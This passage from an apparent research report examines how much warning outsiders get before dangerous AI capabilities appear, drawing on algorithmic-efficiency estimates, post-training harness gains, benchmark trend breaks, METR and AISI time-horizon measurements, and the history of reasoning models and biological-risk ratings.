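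But Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that developers may have found methods suited to large scales because they were scaling up. While budgets were growing about fourfold or fivefold a year, developers had little reason to look for methods that make the best use of a small, fixed budget. A company that couldn't get more chips would have a reason to, as would an AI system told to improve itself on the hardware it already has. They conclude that rapid self-improvement might still be possible if research shifted toward such methods.

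The experience of the Chinese company DeepSeek gives this argument some support. Export controls limited its access to the best chips, and it trained its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used about 31 million hours on more powerful chips for its largest Llama 3.1 model. Josephson credits better algorithms for much of the difference. But he adds that the methods that helped DeepSeek most work best at scale, so its success isn't evidence that small budgets are enough.

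If Cunningham's team is right, outsiders could lose the extra warning that scaling up provides just when they are relying on it. A cap on training compute, for example, would encourage researchers to look for methods that don't need more compute. Nobody has yet shown that many such methods exist, though, and academic researchers with small budgets have always had a reason to look for them.

### A contest made of small steps

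The best public record of progress at a small fixed scale is the NanoGPT speedrun. Contestants use eight top-end chips to train a language model of about 124 million parameters to a set level of error as fast as they can. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold improvement. The average record was less than 5% faster than the one before.

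METR classified the 77 records by how original each idea was, with help from an AI coding tool. Shallow and moderate ideas produced about a 21-fold speed-up, while deep ideas produced only about a 1.5-fold speed-up. One contestant gained 30% largely by switching to a newly released software library. Ideas that contestants imported directly from elsewhere produced a 6.7-fold speed-up, compared with 3.0-fold for ideas they adapted and 1.6-fold for ideas they invented. Inventions became more common after the contest had caught up with the state of the art.

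At least one invention from the contest was later used in models thousands of times larger. This was Muon, a new rule for adjusting a model's parameters, which was introduced in the third record and later adopted by the Chinese companies behind Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Someone who followed the contest closely could have noticed Muon early, but it was one of 77 records, and no one could have told from the contest how well it would work at that size.

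AI agents contributed to four of the records, none of which METR rated as deep. One of these agents found that one of the program's settings had had no effect for months, which people had missed. It's hard to tell whether agents are worse than people at finding deep ideas, because there are so few cases and each one was shared with a human contributor. The list of records also leaves out every failed attempt.

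The contest can't settle whether AI progress in general consists of small steps, because the model has to stay about the same size and learn from the same data. Those rules exclude the kind of gain that Gundlach's team considers most important. Two analyses that extend the record back to 2019, when OpenAI trained GPT-2, estimate that compute efficiency improved 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year. That is well below the threefold a year usually assumed for the field, as one would expect if much of the field's progress depends on scale or data.

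### How fast, and from what

For Epoch AI, Ho collected published estimates of the overall rate of algorithmic progress and found error ranges that together run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. One common approach is to measure how quickly the compute needed for about the same level of ability falls from model to model. This can produce absurd results when there are few models to compare. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used roughly a fifth of the compute. If that monthly gain continued for a year, the improvement would be 5¹²-fold, or about 244 million-fold.

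The other approach fits a statistical model to many systems, and its results depend on the model's assumptions. Ho's 2024 analysis relied on the assumption that all companies had equally good algorithms at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill showed that dropping this assumption could lower the estimated growth rate by up to a factor of nine. Ho's best guess is now that better methods and data together bring a tenfold gain each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

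This range makes it hard to estimate how many months of warning a new method takes away. The fivefold gain that removed about seven months in the earlier example would remove about five at Ho's central rate, more than eight at his low rate and about three and a half at his high rate. When ordinary progress is faster, each new idea shortens the warning by less, but there is also less time before the threshold is reached.

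Ho doubts that new network designs could explain a tenfold gain in efficiency each year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the later model would be about a million times more efficient, yet their designs are fairly similar. He thinks better data explains much of the rest. Companies have moved from raw web pages to carefully selected text, tasks written by experts and material generated by other models. DistilBERT, an early example of a model that learned from another, kept 97% of the original's performance for 3% of the compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the original, so the method is better for making efficient copies of existing models than for building more capable ones.

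Byrnes, who points out that he has never trained a language model himself, divides the improvements into five kinds:

- **Learning algorithms.** Apart from the transformer, he thinks these have brought less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year.
- **Longer inputs.** New methods let models work with much more text at once. He considers them important but can't put a number on them.
- **Optimisation for particular hardware.** This can save a lot at first, but it has a ceiling, since a chip can't be busy more than 100% of the time.
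- **Better data.** This includes expert-written material and text generated by stronger models.
- **Changes that efficiency doesn't measure.** Examples are learning from human feedback, long reasoning before an answer, handling images and using tools.

As a check, Byrnes looks at nanochat, a program that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. He suggests splitting this reduction into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for learning algorithms, 2.5 for optimisation and 8 for data. He chose these factors because they seemed plausible and didn't measure them.

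Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described much faster progress. In a 2025 passage that Byrnes quotes, he wrote that every frontier company regularly finds gains of about 1.2-fold, sometimes about 2-fold, and "every once in a while" about 10-fold. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, these gains equal a little under one month, three months and ten months of progress. Only the largest would cause serious trouble for a developer that expected to reach dangerous capabilities in a year. Amodei guessed that all the gains together came to about fourfold a year. Byrnes suspects that this counts some improvements twice, for instance when engineers restore the efficiency that a cluster lost by growing.

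Byrnes's fifth kind is the most worrying for warning time. The first four reduce the compute needed for abilities that more compute would also have produced, so someone who tracks effective compute has a chance of anticipating them. With the fifth, a model that has learned to use tools or reason at length may do things that no affordable increase in scale would have produced, and effective compute would then be a poor guide to its abilities.

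### At the frontier and below it

Data on released models suggests that performance at the frontier depended more on compute than on algorithmic ideas, at least until early 2025. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used each model's training compute, release date and developer to explain its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Compute explained 80% to 90% of the performance of the best models.

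Progress shared by all developers raised efficiency 7.5-fold between the first and last parts of that period, or very roughly 3.5-fold a year. Over the same time, the compute behind the top-scoring model rose by an estimated factor of nearly 5,000. The increase in compute alone could account for the whole improvement from Meta's Llama 2 to GPT-4.5. Outsiders who tracked only compute would have had a reasonable idea of how the best scores would rise.

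Ideas may have contributed more than the remaining 10% to 20%, because this kind of analysis attributes the extra benefit to compute when a method works better at larger scales. It also can't detect the transformer's advantage if almost every model in the sample is a transformer. Mertens and colleagues relied on outside estimates of the compute behind several leading models, although scale still dominated when they left those models out. More importantly, they excluded reasoning models, which have since changed the trend.

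Ideas mattered much more away from the frontier. The compute needed to reach a modest score fell 50-fold among the major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when smaller developers were included. Even within one company, some models used compute about 40 times more efficiently than others. A government that monitors the largest clusters might therefore anticipate the first model with a dangerous capability but get little warning of the models that match it with less compute. Once those models arrived, the safeguards would have to work against many more developers.

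### Improving a finished model

Developers can also improve a model after its main training, and these changes leave the fewest traces. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed methods such as teaching a model to use a web browser, asking it to reason step by step and choosing the best of many answers. Most of the methods they could measure improved test results more than using five times as much training compute would have, and some more than using twenty times as much. The table gives five of their estimates.

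| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on factual, maths and date questions | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Reasoning step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a second model | Over 26 on a maths test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
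| An agent that plans and learns from its mistakes | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times |
| Learning to follow instructions from human examples and ratings | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | About 0.3% | Unchanged |

At fifteenfold yearly growth, a twentyfold gain equals about 13 months of progress, but only on the test in question. Extra training compute usually improves a model at almost everything, whereas a calculator helps only with arithmetic. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, had little confidence in any single figure, and couldn't tell how much several methods would achieve together.

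The low cost of these methods makes advance warning difficult. Fine-tuning, the short extra training that some of them require, typically cost less than 1% of the original training and sometimes less than 0.01%. For GPT-4, whose training compute cost an estimated $50 million, that would be less than $500,000 and less than $5,000 respectively. Thousands of organisations can afford this, and none would need to build a data centre. The paper therefore recommended a safety buffer large enough to cover improvements made to a model after it passes its tests.

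Newer work focuses on the harness, the software around a model that controls what information it gets, which tools it can use and how it proceeds. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of such systems, reports that the same model, GPT-4o, solved 23.2% of a set of software problems with one harness and 38.8% with another. Replacing the model while keeping the harness unchanged made a bigger difference, raising the score from 49.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 73.2% with Claude Opus 4.

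A better harness may give a model new abilities, or it may only make existing ones more reliable. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Elicitation or Expansion?* by giving models many attempts at each task. On a legal classification test, a 20-billion-parameter model with an optimised harness beat a 120-billion-parameter model by 16 percentage points on single attempts. With 64 attempts per task, the larger model solved 60% of the tasks at least once and the smaller one 56%. Most of the smaller model's improvement came from tasks it could already solve occasionally.

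If a model succeeds at a dangerous task once in 64 attempts, someone may later build a harness that makes it succeed most of the time, so the rare success gives testers an early warning. A test that allows only one attempt would probably miss it. On the hardest questions in two other tests, none of the optimised harnesses the team selected did better than a larger model or one that reasoned for longer.

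However, repeated attempts can still miss a capability. One question was who had produced the film *Blow Out*. With the original harness, the model never found the relevant page in 128 attempts, because its second search repeated the question. With the optimised harness, it searched for the name it had just discovered and answered correctly 122 times. Even thousands of attempts with the original harness might have given a tester no sign that the model could answer the question.

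Elaborate harnesses may matter less as models improve. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) had models build machine-learning systems under equal time limits. Letting a model read files and run its own code helped by far the most. After that, adding search strategies or teams of agents brought no significant further gain. With every frontier model they tried, a single agent with a few simple tools did at least as well as four specialised harnesses, though a weaker model may have benefited from one of the four.

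If this also holds for dangerous tasks, a developer that tests a strong model with basic tools and plenty of time will see most of the capability outsiders could get from it with a more elaborate harness. But the experiments covered only machine-learning and scientific tasks, and hacking or laboratory work may need more specialised tools. The experiments also tested only changes that people had already invented.

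Models can now invent some harness improvements themselves. *Self-Harness* (2026) describes a system in which a model studies records of its own failures, proposes changes to its harness and keeps those that pass a test, while its parameters stay the same. A company could run this process continuously after release. The model its customers use in December might then be noticeably more capable than the one its safety team tested in June, with no new training run to prompt another test.

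## Benchmark records and trend breaks

Outsiders rarely see the experiments in which a company learns that a new method works, but they see the test scores of the models it releases. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score models, and the history of its record scores shows whether progress came evenly or in bursts.

### Record improvements up to 2021

In *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, Erdil and Sevilla (2023) collected 1,552 record improvements on 435 AI benchmarks, up to November 2021. The average benchmark had fewer than four improvements and none had more than 13, which is too few to study any benchmark by itself. So they first looked for a pattern in 1,731 records from 25 series of speedruns, in which players try to finish a computer game as fast as possible. In both datasets, successive improvements tended to get smaller.

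They converted each error rate *R* into log odds, *L* = ln(*R*/(1 − *R*)). Cutting errors from 50% to 27% lowers *L* by 1, and so does cutting them from 5% to 1.9%. Their formula for the size of an improvement is

log(*L*ₜ − *L*ₜ₊₁) = *α* + *β* log *t* + *ε*

Here *t* counts the records so far, *α* sets the size of a benchmark's first improvement, *β* sets how quickly later improvements shrink, and *ε* is random noise. For AI benchmarks *β* was about −0.57, so the tenth improvement is typically a little over a quarter of the size of the first. When Erdil and Sevilla used the formula to predict the latest record on 254 benchmarks, the average error was 10.6%, compared with 16.9% for always predicting no improvement.

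The chance term matters most for warning time. It is large enough that 95% of improvements fall within a range whose largest value is about 54 times its smallest. Erdil and Sevilla concluded that improvements ten times the usual size are possible but make up at most one in fifty. At that rate, the collection would contain up to 31 of them, or one for every 14 benchmarks. Someone watching a hundred benchmarks should therefore expect to see several, but probably none on any particular benchmark.

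An improvement can also be disruptive without being ten times the usual size. Measured in log odds, AlexNet's gain in 2012 was only about five times the previous year's gain in the same competition, but it exceeded three years of progress at the earlier rate.

Erdil and Sevilla also noticed that some speedruns switched abruptly from slow to fast progress and stayed fast. They left these trend breaks out of their model because only a few series had one and none clearly had two. Their once-in-fifty figure therefore covers single steps and doesn't measure how often the pace changes. The most important change in AI since then has been a change of pace.

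### A faster trend since 2024

Most benchmarks last only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right, so researchers who want a longer record have to combine several. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) did this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability *C* and the benchmark's difficulty *D*, with the formula score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)). Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1 and equals one half when *C* equals *D*, and *α* sets how steep the curve is. This lets researchers place two models on the same scale even if the models never took the same test.

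Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). On its scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested whether progress had sped up on four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizons, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and a coding test called WeirdML V2. The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. The slowest was a single straight line. Another used separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models, and a third was a line that could bend at one date. The other five curved upwards, and the fastest would reach infinity on a particular date.

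A flexible curve can always fit old data, so the researchers judged the curves by their predictions. They fitted each curve to the data up to some date, measured its error on the next six months of scores, then moved the date forward by one data point and repeated this. They also checked whether the same curve still predicted best when they dropped individual data points or defined the frontier differently.

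The two separate lines predicted best across the ECI, the time horizons and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started a step above the other models and then improved two to three times as fast. On any single measure, several of the upward curves predicted about as well, so the study is good evidence that progress accelerated but poor evidence of the exact rate.

Scores on WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted them best. The benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers' recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such conditions. The record also includes only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so it might not show a change even if one occurred.

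The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics. Both suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers, and Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much in other areas. A program can check whether an attack on a computer system worked, but checking advice about growing a pathogen requires a laboratory. The acceleration is therefore a better guide to the warning time for hacking than for biological weapons.

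Epoch AI later updated the two lines with data from 1 September 2026. The best reasoning models had gained 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 a year for the best non-reasoning models. The table extends the non-reasoning line past its last model, GPT-4.5, to show how far the frontier had moved above that line.

| Date | Trend for reasoning models | Older trend, extended | Lead, in months of progress at the older rate |
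|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 137.3 | 132.6 | 9 |
| June 2025 | 147.6 | 137.3 | 19 |
| June 2026 | 162.0 | 143.7 | 34 |

The initial step put scores about nine months ahead of the earlier trend, and the faster rate added another 25 months by June 2026. In September 2024, a developer planning from the earlier trend would have expected a capability at 162 points to take more than four and a half years, but it arrived in 21 months. The size of the step is uncertain because the 90% interval for o1-mini, the first record-setting reasoning model, runs from 133 to 138 points. If its true score was at the low end, there was hardly any step, and almost all of the lost warning time came from the faster rate.

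### Whether reasoning models caused the change

The date of the change doesn't quite fit the explanation that reasoning models caused it. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI fitted two straight lines, joined at one point, to the best ECI scores from December 2021 to December 2025. The best fit placed the join at 8 April 2024, when the rate rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. OpenAI released its first reasoning models five months later, on 12 September. The 90% interval for the break ends on 19 August, which is also before that release. Ho and colleagues also found a break in April 2024. In METR's time horizons, however, Epoch AI found the break in October 2024, which fits the reasoning-model explanation much better.

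Progress seems to have sped up as well among models that don't reason at length. According to Epoch AI's updated scores, the best score among these models rose only 1.4 points in the 13 months from GPT-4 to the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, then 10 points in the next stretch of less than 11 months, up to GPT-4.5. Reasoning in text before answering can't explain this faster gain. Epoch AI points out that developers made several changes within the same few months, including heavier use of reinforcement learning after the main training and more compute for each answer. Reinforcement learning can also improve models that answer at once, so it could have raised scores before the first reasoning model came out.

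There are also reasons to distrust the April date. The method forced the two trend lines to meet, so it could not show a sudden jump. If scores jumped in September and then rose faster, the best-fitting joined lines would have to bend before September to match the higher scores. Epoch AI's later trend lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, extended backwards, cross in February 2024, seven months before any reasoning model was available. The method would therefore report a break in roughly early 2024 even if reasoning models had caused all of the acceleration. The slow progress just before April may also be an illusion, since the uncertainty interval for GPT-4's score is more than nine points wide.

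The joined-lines method can't settle what caused the change, but the gains among non-reasoning models suggest that at least part of it came before reasoning models. If so, there was no single new method whose announcement would have alerted outsiders to the change in pace. They would have had to notice it from the scores, and in the summer of 2024 there were too few scores to show it.

### Time horizons for software and hacking

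METR's time horizons are easier to connect with dangerous capabilities because they measure how much work a model can do by itself. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., March 2025) reported that the time horizon at a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that the trend might have accelerated in 2024.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), released in January, revised the estimates with a larger set of tasks. The doubling time was still 196 days for the whole period since 2019, but it was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes, with a range from 170 to 729. Reaching a working month of 167 hours from there would take five doublings, or about 32 months at the 196-day rate, 21 months at the 131-day rate and 14 months at the 89-day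 rate.

Part of the apparent acceleration came from changes to METR's test. METR had increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number that take a person eight hours or longer. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The models hadn't changed, but the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks are better on the whole, but it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the others.

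The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had to revise its hacking trend even more quickly. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses the length of hacking task that a model completes 80% of the time as its measure. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024.

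Suppose a hospital network believed in November that it had to be ready for models with four times the current horizon, and that the work would take nine months. At the old estimate, the horizon would take 16 months to double twice, so the network could wait until the following summer to start. At the new estimate, two doublings would take 9.4 months, and three of those months had passed before the new estimate came out. Even if the network had started work the day it came out, it would have finished more than two months late.

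Then two models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, far exceeded the faster trend as well. In the spring of 2026, AISI could not yet tell whether they were isolated exceptions or the start of a still faster trend. Results from so few models are consistent with a wide range of estimates. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an online analysis of Mythos Preview's benchmark scores, put the speed-up at between 1.86 and 4.28 times.

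AISI's trend doesn't depend much on any single earlier model, since leaving one out gives a doubling time of between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The bigger problem is that only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even though AISI had limited it to 2.5 million tokens per task (tokens are the units of text a model reads and writes). Without the limit, the newest models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate a time horizon at all.

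AISI also saw an improvement that no release schedule would have predicted, because it came from a later version of Mythos Preview with the same name as the model in AISI's first report. AISI tests models on two simulated company networks, and this version was the first to break all the way through the second one, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

METR has run into the same ceiling. Since May 2026, its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Each evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and METR had not published results for several important models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. A November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". This loss of precision makes a new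 acceleration harder to detect, because it would show up first in the strongest models.

### A test that went from nearly 0% to 70%

A new benchmark can also be too hard to give any warning. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal themselves. Chollet (2026) reported that people could solve all of the games and that the best AI systems scored below 1%. ARC Prize (2026), which runs the test, put frontier AI's score at 0.26% at the launch on 25 March 2026.

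ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that a single model later reached 62.7% on the standard setup. In November, Mowshowitz quoted ARC Prize's figure of 70.3% for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. In about eight months, the test had gone from being too hard to tell models apart to being mostly solved.

Steady progress in capability could produce a benchmark record that looks like a leap. Ho and colleagues' method relates a model's capability to its score with an S-shaped curve. The curve is almost flat where capability is far below the benchmark's difficulty, so a large gain there barely moves the score. A model exactly halfway in capability between one that scores 0.26% and one that scores 62.7% would score only about 6%. Ho and colleagues add that they probably overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them. Forecasts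 that use these estimates are therefore likely to predict that models will pass a new test later than they actually do.

Some of the leap was probably real. ARC Prize calls GPT-6 Astra a "step-function change" in what frontier models can do. Before the launch, its staff had expected AI systems to keep needing many more moves than people to learn a new game. On the setup adapted to OpenAI's models, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the levels.

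Reading a model's failed attempts can reveal more than its near-zero score. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how those two models, both from April, failed. They often understood what a single action did but didn't work out the general rule behind it. They also mistook a game for a different one they knew from training, or completed a level without learning anything they could use on the next. Models that make these mistakes are closer to success than models that press buttons at random, although both might score about 0%. A company testing for a dangerous capability could learn something similar by reading its model's attempts, if it has time.

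The result also depended heavily on how ARC Prize ran the model. In the standard setup, only the notes a model writes carry over from one move to the next. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning, and GPT-6 Astra scored up to 99.9% with it. The same model scored 17.5% with the standard setup and a low limit on reasoning. A tester who ran only that version would have reported that the model mostly fails, even though a change of software was enough to make it succeed almost every time.

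### How long a trend break takes to confirm

A sudden jump in capability shows up in the scores of the model that makes it, if the benchmark can measure it. A faster rate of progress is harder to see, because at first it looks like one or two good releases. Ho and colleagues estimated the delay using simulated data in which the rate of progress suddenly doubled. With moderate noise and every developer speeding up, their method detected the change within two to three months. Detection took about four times as long on average when the noise was raised from half the normal level to four times that level.

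The method detected accelerations quickly but also raised many false alarms. In simulations where nothing had changed, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. If there were a one-in-ten chance that the pace of progress had doubled, and the method never missed a doubling, fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be correct. Ho and colleagues recommend using it only to decide what to investigate. When they ran it on real scores, the one clear acceleration in the record, in April 2024, came out as a 1.95-fold increase, which fell just short of their twofold threshold and would not have triggered an alarm.

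A stricter test produces fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real change. Epoch AI gives a range in which the next record-setting model should fall 90% of the time if the current trend continues. In June 2026, the top of this range was about five points above the trend line, so a model could be four months ahead of the trend without looking unusual. If the rate of progress doubled at that point, a typical new record would exceed the range only after about five months. In the earlier example, the doubled rate would bring a capability that was 12 months away to within six months. A developer who waited for a record above the range would have one month left for nine months of work, even though no single model had made a large jump.

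Confirming the 2024 acceleration took far longer than five months. Six months after the first reasoning models came out, Kwa and colleagues could say only that the trend might have accelerated. Epoch AI published what it called strong evidence in April 2026, 19 months after those models. By then, according to its updated trend, the frontier had advanced about as far as it would have in three and a half years at the older rate.

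Access to internal data doesn't remove the delay. METR published its estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic in November 2026, 13 months after the date from which it measured the faster rate. Bot Mutiny reports that even then, METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

Public scores were even less help, because whether progress seemed to have sped up depended on whether it was measured just after a release or just before one. On Epoch AI's list, the top score rose by 12.8 points a year from September 2024 to October 2025, and by 18.2 points a year from then until the release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The rate had increased by a factor of 1.4, the same figure METR found when it included other developers. But no model on the list beat Claude Fable 5 during the rest of the summer. Someone who repeated the calculation on 1 September, before much stronger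 models came out in the autumn, would have found a rate of 13.5 points a year and almost no acceleration.

Safety rules that depend on an observed acceleration have this delay built in. Anthropic's rule, as quoted in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), partly avoids it because the rule applies when the company either sees AI double the rate of progress or expects it to. The same paper proposes an industry-wide threshold, met when a model speeds up AI progress to at least five times the trend rate for at least three months. At that pace, three months would bring 15 months of ordinary progress, so a dangerous capability that had been 12 months away would exist after less than two and a half months, before anyone could show that the threshold had been met.

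## Two recent jumps: reasoning models and Claude Mythos Preview

Outsiders see a jump in benchmark scores only after the model behind it exists. For two recent jumps, interviews and company documents also show who could have known what before then. The first came with reasoning models in September 2024. The second came with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 but considered too good at hacking to release to everyone.

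### Reasoning models before 2024

The main ideas behind reasoning models were public years before the models. In January 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed that large language models do much better on arithmetic word problems when the prompt contains examples worked out step by step. Two months later Eric Zelikman and colleagues at Stanford and Google had a model write out its reasoning, kept the attempts that reached the right answer, trained the model on them and repeated the process. In May 2023 an OpenAI team led by Hunter Lightman published a system in which a second model checked each step of a solution. By choosing the best of many attempts, the system solved 78% of a sample of competition maths problems.

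Someone who had read all three papers could have guessed that training models to reason would improve them, but not when or by how much. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, says in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that the company had been developing the idea since 2021. Noam Brown, who joined OpenAI after years of work on poker programs, had found that letting a program think before it acted could help as much as making the model 1,000 to 100,000 times larger. But in late 2021 he expected a general version for language models to take a long time. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told him it might not be that hard.

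In Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, Brown recalls that much of the early work failed. Lightman changed his mind when a model trained with the new method beat all the specialised maths systems his group had built. When the model got stuck, it wrote that it had made a mistake and went back to try another approach, which he had not expected from a language model.

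In Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, Brown dates the first "very conclusive signs of life" to October or November 2023. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, so for ten or eleven months its researchers had good evidence, unavailable to the public, that the method worked.

The public did get a hint in late November 2023, just after OpenAI's board had dismissed and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman. Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) described a project called Q*, which some staff thought might be a breakthrough towards AGI. Two sources told Reuters about a letter warning the board of a dangerous discovery, but Reuters had not seen the letter. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers reportedly warned internally about breakthrough AI discovery "Q-Star"* cites a source who told The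 Verge that the board never received one.

The only ability the sources described was solving grade-school maths problems. GPT-4 already answered about 92% of a standard set of such problems, so readers had good reason to be unimpressed. Altman had also told a summit the day before his dismissal that he had watched OpenAI push back the frontier of discovery within "the last couple weeks". His remark fits Brown's date well, but a government could hardly have planned around it. By July 2024 the press had learned the project's later name, Strawberry, but there were still no public test results.

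Some insiders were also unimpressed. OpenAI's staff argued about whether the results would carry over to other tasks and which projects should give up computing power for them. Brown describes a colleague who knew about the discovery, thought the company was making too much of it, and left for a rival laboratory. This person reconsidered only after o1 came out, when the rival changed its whole research agenda in response. The rival apparently got no warning from employing someone who knew about the breakthrough.

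### How quickly others followed

Rivals produced their own versions within months of OpenAI showing that the method worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a preview of its reasoning model R1 on 20 November 2024, ten weeks after o1-preview, and Google released an experimental reasoning model in December. On 20 January 2025, a little over four months after o1-preview, DeepSeek released the full R1, which anyone could download, and described how it was trained. Anthropic followed in February with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

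OpenAI had published little about how it trained o1, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users. Its rivals may have been close already, but how quickly they followed suggests that knowing the method worked was a large part of what they had been missing. A government that first took reasoning models seriously in September 2024 would have had four months before it also had to consider ones that no company controlled.

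OpenAI's own models also kept improving quickly. *Reasoning models beginning with OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 transformed the industry* reports that the early reasoning model reached the 62nd percentile of human competitors in competitive programming, while GPT-4o reached the 11th. OpenAI announced the much stronger o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025.

McGrew thinks this is normal for a new technique, because developers have not yet applied the compute, data and efficiency improvements they already have. For example, the team training o1 already wanted it to use tools while it reasoned, but needed another six months to get this working in o3. So a successful new method may be followed within months by several further improvements that don't need a new data centre.

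### The first warnings about biological weapons

OpenAI rated o1-preview a "medium" risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, up from "low" for GPT-4o. The model helped trained experts plan an attack significantly more than Google did, but *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* points out that this doesn't show whether it could help a novice. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI classifies o1 AI models as medium risk for persuasion and bioweapons*, OpenAI justified stopping at medium by saying that such experts already know a great deal and that non-experts couldn't use the model to create a biological threat.

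The first clear warning about novices came five months later, on 25 February, when OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) stated that several tests indicated its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. OpenAI's highest-paying subscribers had been using deep research, a version of o3 that searches the web and writes reports, since 2 February.

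The test results were mixed. On 350 questions about fixing problems in virology experiments, a version without the final safety training scored 62%, and even the older models beat the average human score. On 108 questions about finding errors in laboratory protocols, the best version scored 28%, well below the median PhD scientist's 42%. OpenAI therefore gave its warning partly because it expected its models to keep improving quickly.

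Anthropic reached a similar view that week. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far enough below the company's weapons threshold for Anthropic to release it under its ordinary protections, but Anthropic expected later models to soon approach or cross that threshold. It decided to give its next flagship model stronger protections whether or not tests had shown they were necessary. It did so for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, as Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* explains.

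In April OpenAI judged that o3 did not reach its "high" threshold, which for biology means meaningful help to a novice. Jackson (2025) reported in *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Create Bioweapons* that OpenAI said in June it expected upcoming models to reach that threshold. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* said the company was already putting safeguards in place. In July it treated ChatGPT agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer, as "high". According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the company did this as a precaution and had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

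The amount of notice before July 2025 depends on which sign a person would have acted on.

| Sign | Who could see it | Date | Notice before July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusive results from the new method | OpenAI's researchers | October or November 2023 | 20 or 21 months |
| Press reports about Q* | Anyone, without confirmation | November 2023 | 20 months |
| Medium rating for o1-preview | Anyone | September 2024 | 10 months |
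| "On the cusp" of helping novices | Anyone | February 2025 | Under 5 months |
| Forecast that upcoming models would be "high" | Anyone | June 2025 | 1 month |

If adequate safeguards take nine months, as in the earlier example, someone who started at the medium rating would have been ready a month early, while someone who waited for the February warning would have been more than four months late. Both may have had more time than this, because July 2025 is when OpenAI decided to act as if the capability existed, and the capability itself may have come later. The two companies had safeguards in place on time largely because they didn't wait for proof.

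### How much of the jump came from the idea

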